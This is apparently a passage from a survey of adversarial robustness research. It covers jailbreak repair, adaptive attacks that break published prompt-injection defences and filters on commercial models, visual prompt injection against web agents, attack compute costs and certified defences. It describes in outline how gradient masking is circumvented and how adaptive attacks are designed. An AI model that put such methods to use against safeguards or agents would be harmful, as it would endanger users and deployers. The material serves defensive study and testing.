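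Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers retrained the screen on only the observed examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the generated variants. A simpler repair, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also worked well on jailbreaks of the same kind but lost much more of its effect than retraining did on altered versions.

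The altered attacks were still variants of strategies used in the repair, and Peng and colleagues wrote them in advance. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the repair worked might design attacks around it. They became interested in repair because fixed defences had a poor record. Public attacks broke representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, within hours of its release.

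Tensor Trust, an online game, provides evidence from real attackers. Each player writes instructions to make a language model guard an account and tries to break into other players' accounts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 records from June 2023 to February 2024 in *What Victims Take Away*. The game showed players the full text of every attack against them, so they could repair their defences.

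Owners returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins, so most victims did not react. Of the owners who returned, 78% had changed their defence by then. Where a comparison with other defenders over the same period was possible, the change cut the success rate of later attacks from the same family by 24.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 36 points. But across all the break-ins that led to a change, the exact text that had broken in still worked 36% of the time, down from 86%.

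The same records also helped attacks spread. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks the player had not received. Where the owner returned within a week, 62% of break-ins had led to a changed defence after one day, and 37% to the owner using that family of attack on another player. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools might describe the technique without showing the attack's full text. The players were mostly using 2023 models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the game rewarded attacks, so the rates may be very different elsewhere.

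#### How this differs from patching software

Software companies also release imperfect products and fix them after someone finds a flaw. A software fix often changes an identifiable piece of code, and if it is correct, the old exploit no longer works on updated machines. Retraining a screen or rewriting a model's instructions usually makes an attack succeed less often but doesn't block it completely, as the 36% in Tensor Trust illustrates. These changes can also affect how the system treats harmless requests, so the developer has to retest ordinary behaviour after each one.

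A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, an advantage over most software makers. If a company has published its model's weights, people can keep using the old version, with its weaknesses, for as long as they like.

The case for repair depends on how much harm happens first. Suppose $r_0$ attacks succeed each day before the repair and $r_1$ after it, the repair takes $\Delta t$ days, and each success does harm $c$. Over $D$ days, the total harm is

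$$c\,\big[r_0\,\Delta t+r_1(D-\Delta t)\big].$$

If 100 attacks succeed each day and it takes three days to deploy a fix that stops 93.6% of them, about 473 succeed in a 30-day month, compared with 3,000 without the fix. About 300 of the 473 succeed in the first three days. This is a great improvement for spam, but a fix can't take back weapon instructions that a system has already given out.

Peng and colleagues accept this limit and add that attackers' behavior matters. Repair works better if misuse needs many exchanges with the model over a long period, or if people first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, where the developer can notice it. The repair time also starts only when the developer detects the attack, so someone who finds a jailbreak, uses it once and tells no one may never trigger a repair. Rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks can help, particularly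 if honest testers find the same weaknesses as criminals.

### Does general capability help?

The evidence is mixed on whether size alone makes models more robust. More capable models might resist attacks without any special defence, since people are hard to fool with fog or a few changed pixels. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal tested two networks trained against $L_\infty$ changes. The larger, WideResNet-28-10, did slightly better than ResNet-18 under that attack (49.9% compared with 47.5%) but worse when the attacker had a choice of attacks (1.1% compared with 2.5%). With the variation penalty, the larger network led by about two points instead. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a larger classifier behind the purifier raised accuracy under $L_\infty$ changes from 72.9% to 76.4%. In these tests, a bigger network helped most when combined with a method designed to carry over to new attacks.

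Language models of similar size can differ greatly in robustness, and the more capable models are not always the more robust ones. The table gives percentages for four models from the AttentionSwitch study before any defence was added.

| Model | MMLU | Attacks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 63.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.1 | 87.5 |
| Vicuna | 50.4 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek | 49.2 | 61.7 |

The model with the best knowledge score rejected the fewest attacks. But the comparison covers only four models, which their developers trained differently, so it can't show that greater ability makes a model more vulnerable. A likelier explanation is that training to refuse harmful requests matters more than general knowledge.

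*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) studied the effect of model size more systematically, using families of language models on classification tasks. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Under adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation to reach the same robustness. Attack success also rose smoothly with the computation spent on the search. In every model studied, the attacker needed less computation to keep up than the defender needed to improve. Extrapolating these trends suggested that the balance might shift towards the defender with much larger models.

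A model can also use more computation when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they reply, and developers can let them reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, without adversarial training against the attacks it used. In many of the tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

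Extra reasoning is attractive as a defence against unseen attacks because it does not depend on the form of the attack. It helps most where the model's instructions are clear and the attack only distracts from them. Where it is debatable whether a request is allowed, more reasoning may not settle the question, and Zaremba and colleagues found cases where it did not stop attacks. An attacker can also target the reasoning itself, by getting the model to cut it short or to reason about something useless.

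Better models can also help with repair. When Peng and colleagues used the strongest model instead of the weakest to write practice jailbreaks, attack success against the retrained screen fell by about 40%, although the improvement was not steady from one model to the next. Attackers can use capable models to write jailbreaks too, and two of the six strategies in that study already relied on a language model to write prompts and revise them after each refusal.

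## How should a defence be tested, and how do current systems do?

AttentionSwitch let through about four times as many attacks in an adaptive test as in a static one, and other defences have shown much wider gaps. A static test runs a fixed list of existing attacks and counts how many succeed. A defence can pass such a test without being robust. For example, a filter that blocks only exact copies of the listed prompts would stop every attack in the test, but an attacker could get past it by changing one word.

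Let $s(a,D)$ be the share of goals for which attack $a$ gets the wanted output from a system with defence $D$. If $A_0$ is the fixed list and $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack that the threat model allows, then

$$\max_{a\in A_0}s(a,D)\ \le\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}s(a,D).$$

A static test measures the left side. The defender needs to know the right side, but there are too many attacks for anyone to compute it. An adaptive test gets closer by choosing attacks after studying $D$, and one success proves that the defence can fail. Its result is still only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because a failed attack may just mean that the tester searched badly.

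Ready-made attacks often do badly against a new defence because they were tuned to older ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider non-adaptive tests, which do not tailor the attack to the defence, to be "of very limited utility". They ask designers who have worked hard on a defence to then try as hard as they can to break it. Random testing cannot replace this work. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

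### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from seven papers for telling adversarial images from ordinary ones. Many of the detectors missed adversarial images even when the attacker did not know about the detector. All ten failed when the attacker knew about the detector and chose a loss function to suit it. Other attacks could produce adversarial examples without the statistical properties that the detectors' designers had believed were intrinsic to such examples.

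Carlini and Wagner included the test against an unaware attacker only to show how weak some of the detectors were. They later regretted not saying so, and discouraged other researchers from citing their work as a reason to test against unaware attackers.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand attackers with white-box access, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they spoiled the slopes that guide an attacker's search but left the harmful inputs in place. New attacks within the designers' own limits broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

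A defence can hide its gradient in three ways. The first is to include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the classifier's score is three times the result. At a value of 0.52 the score is 1.5, and a tiny change leaves it at 1.5, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Yet raising the value to 0.56 lifts the score to 1.8. The attacker can run the real defence to get the score, but pretend when computing the slope that the rounding step $g$ leaves its input unchanged:

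$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In the example, this gives a slope of 3, which points in the right direction. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

A defence can also change the input at random each time. The slope from a single run is then mostly noise, and the attacker averages over $n$ random draws $r_i$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

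If the true slope is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, one draw gives the correct sign about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws gives the correct sign about 84% of the time but takes 100 times as much computation.

Finally, some defences clean an image by running it through a network many times. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all these steps. If each of 100 steps has a slope of 0.9, the product is only about 0.00003, and if each has a slope of 1.1, it is nearly 14,000. The attacker can get around this problem by searching only among images that the cleaning process would leave unchanged, which avoids having to calculate slopes through the cleaning steps.

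Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. None of them should occur if the attacker's search is working properly.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker who sees only outputs does better than one who has the weights.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
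- An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time, although it could replace the picture with any other.

The new attacks cut the accuracy of the six broken defences to between 0% and 9%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues showed none of the signs and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, so a defence can withstand adaptive testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the defences that hold up, but notes that it scales poorly to large models.

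### Adaptive tests that did not adapt enough

Designers responded to the criticism, and the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, most of them to the level of an undefended model.

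Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own. Others had searched for inputs using a score that did not measure whether an attack succeeded. Suppose a defence rejects any input that its detector rates above 0.5, and a tester searches only for the input that gives the classifier the highest loss. The search may return an input with a loss of 5 and a detector rating of 0.9, which the system rejects, when another input with a loss of 2 and a rating of 0.3 would have succeeded. More computation would not help, because even a perfect search for the highest loss would return the wrong input.

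The procedure that Tramèr and colleagues followed for each defence was roughly this.

1. Keep to the threat model that the designers stated.
2. Read the paper and the source code, and work out why the original tests might have failed to find attacks.
3. Identify the one or two components on which the defence really depends.
4. Write a score that rises only when the attack comes closer to success.
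5. Try different kinds of search, including some that do not use gradients.
6. Use what each failed attempt reveals to design the next one.

Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. This makes defences hard to compare, since the result depends partly on the tester's skill. The researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the sample was not random. They reported every defence they selected, and they allowed that some of the underlying techniques might still be useful.

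### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models largely dropped these habits. Many papers test a defence on a published set of old jailbreaks, or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. For each of twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success near zero, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

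They used three kinds of automated attack and an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model received the methods section of the defence's paper and made five attempts per session, with 32 sessions for each case. The evolutionary search could send up to 800 queries per scenario. Most of the prompt-injection tests ran in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar. AgentDojo includes a program that can check whether the assistant carried out the attacker's task.

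| Approach | Defence | Success under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | PromptGuard | 94% |
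| Separate detector | Protect AI | 90% |
| Separate detector | Model Armor | 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 95% |
| Secret check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |

The rows are not comparable, because the tests followed each defence's own evaluation and used different tasks and models. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four detectors are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure is how accurately the system performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, which was about the same as with no defence.

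The contrast with static testing is clearest for MetaSecAlign. Its designers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time in the same environment. Information about the defence also made the search more effective. It succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details.

Human participants together did even better than the search, succeeding in all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any of up to several hundred participants succeeded, whereas the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a developer who relied on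 automated tests alone would have missed attacks in nearly a third of these scenarios.

### Results for commercial models

The same experiments tested models sold in 2025. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and security companies, so some were testing their employers' products. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives the median number of queries before the first success. The adaptive tests used 80 scenarios.

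| Model | Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72 | 0 | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76 | 0 | 47 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Model Armor | 61 | 0 | 56 | 76 |
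| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54 | 0 | 49 | 82 |

GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, withstood every static attack even without an added defence, but the adaptive search broke it in 75% of scenarios. An evaluator who ran only the static attacks would have reported perfect security.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of defence. GPT-5 Mini with no added protection resisted the search about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best detector, and it completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks. Defences that only add instructions to the prompt did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro, but one of them, Spotlighting, reduced attack success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues' statement that such defences gave no improvement therefore does not fit their own results for GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger search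 budget would break GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios too, which would mean that Spotlighting made the attacks harder to find but did not remove them.

The contest recorded what share of people's submissions succeeded against the same models. In one scenario without an added defence, 5.8% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 2.3% against GPT-5 at a medium level of reasoning. In another scenario, the figures were 14.3% for xAI's Grok 4 and 0.2% for GPT-5 Mini. Participants varied greatly in skill and some may have sent the same text repeatedly, so these rates are weak evidence of what an expert could do.

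Even a defence that stops all but 0.2% of attacks gives limited protection against many attackers. If a thousand independent submissions each had a 0.2% chance of success, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one worked. Participants beat every challenge in the contest.

All these figures come from a simulated workplace, and a commercial assistant may have other safeguards around the model. The figures are also hard to keep current. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so a later researcher who gets a different result may not be able to tell whether the model or the method changed.

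### How strong an attacker is fair?

One objection to these results is that the attackers could use as much computing power as they liked and, against the detectors, also saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing someone's assistant would probably have neither.

Most successful searches used far fewer than the 800 queries allowed, which weakens this objection. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, half of them needed 13 queries or fewer, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. A patient person could send that many by hand. The missing confidence scores matter more, as does the chance that a company would notice a hundred suspicious attempts and close the account.

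Another objection is that filters still stop casual misuse, and Nasr and colleagues accept this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success of the static attack from 30% to 0%. Suppose 95% of attackers only copy old attacks and 5% can adapt. Using the rates in the table, about 34% of attacks would succeed without the filter and about 4% with it. That is a large benefit for a company trying to reduce nuisance prompt injections, but the filter is much less useful if a single success by an expert would be a disaster.

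Filtering with PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard hardly affected ordinary tasks, but it reduced the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 26%. The researchers doubt that the more protective detectors would keep their advantage if tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

The twelve defences also do not cover every approach. The researchers left out systems that fix an assistant's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems can handle only some kinds of task.

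### What does an attack cost?

An attack success rate does not show how hard the attacker had to work. If one model gives a harmful answer on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, both have a success rate of 100% after ten attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the computation that an attack uses.

The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Running a language model with $P$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about

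$$2PL$$

operations. A model with eight billion parameters therefore uses about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs, on 250 tokens. One step of a gradient-guided search costs far more, because it tests 128 candidate texts and also computes a gradient.

For $n$ harmful requests, the risk after $\lambda$ attempts is the share that have succeeded by then:

$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\text{request } i \text{ succeeds within } \lambda \text{ attempts}\}.$$

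If $\bar C(\lambda)$ is the average computation spent on each request up to that point, plotting $\hat R$ against $\bar C$ shows how quickly the risk rises with spending. The main summary figure is the least computation at which half the requests have succeeded:

$$C_{0.5}=\min_\lambda\big\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}.$$

Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this to ten small open-weight models, using 200 harmful requests and three kinds of attack. The table gives $C_{0.5}$ in TFLOPs for some of the models. "Not reached" means that fewer than half the requests had succeeded after ten steps.

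| Model | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before any safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
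| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, same size with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Tulu 3 was most robust after the first stage of its training. Later stages undid part of that gain, raising the templates' success rate from 50% to 90% in the final version. Extra safety training helped Qwen3 against attacks in ordinary language but made it easier to break with a gradient-guided search. Its protection also varied by category of harm. With the templates, reaching a 50% success rate took about five times as much effort for harassment, the hardest category, as for cybercrime, the easiest.

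An attacker who is free to choose will use whichever working method needs the least compute, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model therefore takes 22.8 TFLOPs, not 399.7. The gradient-guided search took 20 times as much compute on the larger model, but that model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes correspondingly more compute. Most of the increase seems to come from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance to attack.

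The attacks take little computing time in absolute terms. The gradient-guided runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need perfect robustness if attacks cost more than they are worth. None of these models is close to that point for an attacker with a serious purpose.

Computation is also an incomplete measure of what an attack requires. With a hosted model, the company runs the computers, while the attacker pays a fee, risks losing the account and may need expert knowledge to judge the answer. The study used no adaptive attacks or closed frontier models, and it relied on a language model to decide which answers were harmful. "Not reached" is also weak evidence, since the gradient-guided search normally runs for hundreds of steps. Measuring computation and using attacks designed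 for each defence would be more informative together than either would be alone. The median query counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini are a rough version of this combination.

### Agents that browse the web

Agents that use websites on a person's behalf can encounter malicious pop-ups and advertisements. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences for two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot, while a browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. Both ran on Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, and visited mock versions of ten real websites.

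In each test, a pop-up with an ordinary-looking notice led to something harmful that was not visible on the screen. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm. Each kind of agent was tested on 180 pages. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked but did not have its weights. It could test up to ten versions of each page, with a language model revising the page after each attempt.

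With no defence, the fixed pages succeeded 89.3% of the time against the browser-use agent and 92.0% against the computer-use agent. The table shows the range of results with defences in place.

| Defence | Agent | Fixed pages (%) | Adaptive pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which inspects the screen | Browser-use | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| SnapGuard | Computer-use | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction, which checks each action | Browser-use | 70.4 | 74.1 |
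| DeAction | Computer-use | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| Worked examples of caution in the prompt | Browser-use | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Worked examples of caution in the prompt | Computer-use | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| Average of all defences | Browser-use | 81.4 | 92.0 |
| Average of all defences | Computer-use | 78.2 | 91.9 |

Adapting the attack made a large difference only against the few defences that had worked against the fixed pages. Most had already failed there, because the pages used a different kind of attack from the ones their designers had tried. Several of the same defences reduced attack success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose. A static test that contains only obvious attacks can therefore mislead even when no attacker adapts.

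Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. Attack success fell to 0% for both agents, but the share of harmless pop-ups that the detector flagged rose from 1.1% for each agent to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 0% also appears to come from a static test, since the earlier figures it replaces are for fixed pages, and the researchers do not report a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector.

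The main tests used one small model, so a more capable agent might do better. But when the researchers reused successful pages against two larger models, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, without adjusting them, average success was still between 84% and 95%.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, because its problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They note that the problems are harder to solve because text lacks the reliable automatic search for attacks that adversarial training depends on for images, so developers mostly train against attacks they already know.

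Evaluation is harder partly because researchers usually use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. If a defence includes a filter that resembles this judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the defence can get a nearly perfect score without stopping them. A model that refuses everything would also score perfectly, so researchers have to measure usefulness too. There is no agreed test of usefulness for a system that people use for almost anything.

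Rando and colleagues maintain that the new problems really are harder, against the view that they only look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. They warn that a field which cannot make progress on narrow, formal problems has little hope with broader ones. They also dispute the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors because a developer only has to suppress certain outputs. Some recent defences try to do this by finding a direction in the model's activations that signals harmful behaviour. Rando and colleagues reply that detectors for adversarial images used a similar idea and failed once attackers adapted, and that attacks have already got past some of the newer methods.

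A more practical view is that layers of filters and monitoring reduce the risk enough, even if no single layer is secure. Rando and colleagues object that outsiders cannot properly test secret defences.

They say that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. This most directly contradicts the view that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones, though they grant that this may be true on average. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* similarly finds that no defence for models handling both images and text combines practical robustness, proven guarantees and the ability to scale.

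The claim of no progress depends heavily on the measure. A test of whether any jailbreak exists gives the same result for a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred and a model that fails on one in a billion, so it would show no improvement until the last jailbreak was gone. Measures of effort can show smaller gains. The search needed a median of 58 queries to break GPT-5 Mini and 13 to break Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it failed on a quarter of the scenarios for GPT-5 Mini and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a real difference between two models in use at the same time, but it does not establish a trend.

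Whether such gains are enough depends on what a successful attacker can do. Making an attack take four times as long will deter many people who want a rude poem. Rando and colleagues are more concerned about rare successes against increasingly capable models, where one answer could do serious harm and the attacker would have reason to keep trying.

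## Can a defence be proved to hold against every attack?

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack in a stated set can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For an input $x$ and a perturbation set $S(x)$, a certificate is a proof that

$$f(x')=f(x)\ \text{ for every } x'\in S(x).$$

The proof covers every input in the set, so it holds however the attacker searches and whether or not he has the weights. It guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, but not that the answer is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

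A linear classifier is easy to certify. If it answers according to the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, the nearest point where the answer changes is at a distance of

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

With weights of 3 and 4, $b=0$ and an input of (1, 0.5), the score is 5. Dividing it by the length of the weights, also 5, gives 1, so no change smaller than 1 can alter the answer. Deep networks have no such formula. Some programs can determine exactly whether a change of a given size could alter a network's answer on a given input, but in 2019 they worked only on networks of moderate size. Other methods are conservative, meaning that they sometimes fail to certify a safe input.

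### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. They built a new classifier $g$ from an existing one $f$. To classify an image, $g$ makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big].$$

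The noise $\eta$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image closer to $x$ than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where distance is the $L_2$ norm and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, the radius is $0.25\times2.56$, or about 0.64.

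The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise in this example typically has a total size of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier $f$ would suffer most from the move, given only that it answers A for a share $p_A$ of the original copies. It is one that divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. With two classes, a change $\delta$ then lowers the probability of answer A to

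$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves this probability at 75% or more. The probability cannot fall to 50% until the change reaches 0.64, so A keeps its majority against any smaller change.

The theorem does not depend on how $f$ works, so the method can use a network of any size. But nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and accept a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.2 at this noise level. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to about 1.9. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that certifies images nearly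 ten times faster than standard smoothing.

### What the radius covers

A radius of 0.64 is very small for an image. The 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and a change spread evenly over all of them can be no larger than

$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.0017$$

per value. That is about 0.4 of a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An 8-bit image cannot record such a change, so in practice the attacker could alter about 26,700 of the values by one level each, or a single value by 163 levels.

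The same division converts the certificate into one against $L_\infty$ changes, but it then covers changes of only 0.4 of a level, while the common research limit is 8. Changing every value by 8 levels produces an $L_2$ distance of about 12, which is about 19 times the certified radius. The certificate also fails to cover most sideways shifts, because turning just one pixel from black to white produces a distance of 1.7, which already exceeds the radius. Fog, stickers and rotations usually produce much larger distances.

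Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius cannot be improved without more information about $f$. For any change larger than $R$, some classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ switches its majority answer. The classifier in use may still resist that change, but the proof does not guarantee it. A defender can choose noise with a different distribution, such as Laplace noise for $L_1$ changes, but the guarantee still covers only a specified set of changes.

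### Certified accuracy today

A second method builds the limit into the network. A function has a Lipschitz bound of $K$ if moving its input by a distance $r$ changes its output by at most $Kr$. If a two-class network with this bound classifies $x$ by the sign of its score $f(x)$, its answer cannot change within a radius of $|f(x)|/K$. The proof involves no sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty.

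It is hard to find a value of $K$ that is not far too large. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid bound for the whole network, but small excesses compound. With 32 layers and a bound of 1.1 for each, the product is about 21. If the network as a whole never stretches distances, the certified radius is about 21 times smaller than it could be. Designers therefore use layers that behave like rotations, which preserve every distance and so have a bound of 1.

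Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to train such layers with less computation and used it to build networks with up to two billion parameters. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing are now the leading certified methods for $L_2$ changes. The table gives results as percentages. The CIFAR-10 network was also trained on artificially generated images.

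| Method | Images | Radius | Right on unaltered images | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1 | 57 | 37 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 3 | 44 | 12 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |

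At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a certified accuracy of 22.4% is a large improvement on the 14.2% of the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison by Hu and colleagues. It is still well below what smoothing achieved in 2019, although smoothing gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and has to run the network many times for each image. On a set of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

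Both methods lose a good deal of accuracy on ordinary inputs to certify robustness to changes that are mostly too small to see. The table gives no reason to expect that certificates will soon cover the visible changes a real attacker would use.

### Bounds for attacks left out of training

A certificate covers one input at a time. A defender may also want to know how often a model will fail under an attack that was not considered in its design. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, derived a bound on this failure rate for support vector regression, which predicts a range in which a number should lie. These ranges form a band when plotted. Each data point is surrounded by a region $A$ containing every place an attacker could move it to, and the predictor fails if any part of that region lies outside the band.

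During training, the designer protects a short list of places in each region, or none at all. Afterwards, the designer counts the training points whose full region sticks out of the band, and adds those whose protected places touch its edge. If this count is $s$ and there are $N$ training points, the theorem gives two functions such that

$$\underline{\varepsilon}(s)\ \le\ \text{probability of failure under attack}\ \le\ \overline{\varepsilon}(s)$$

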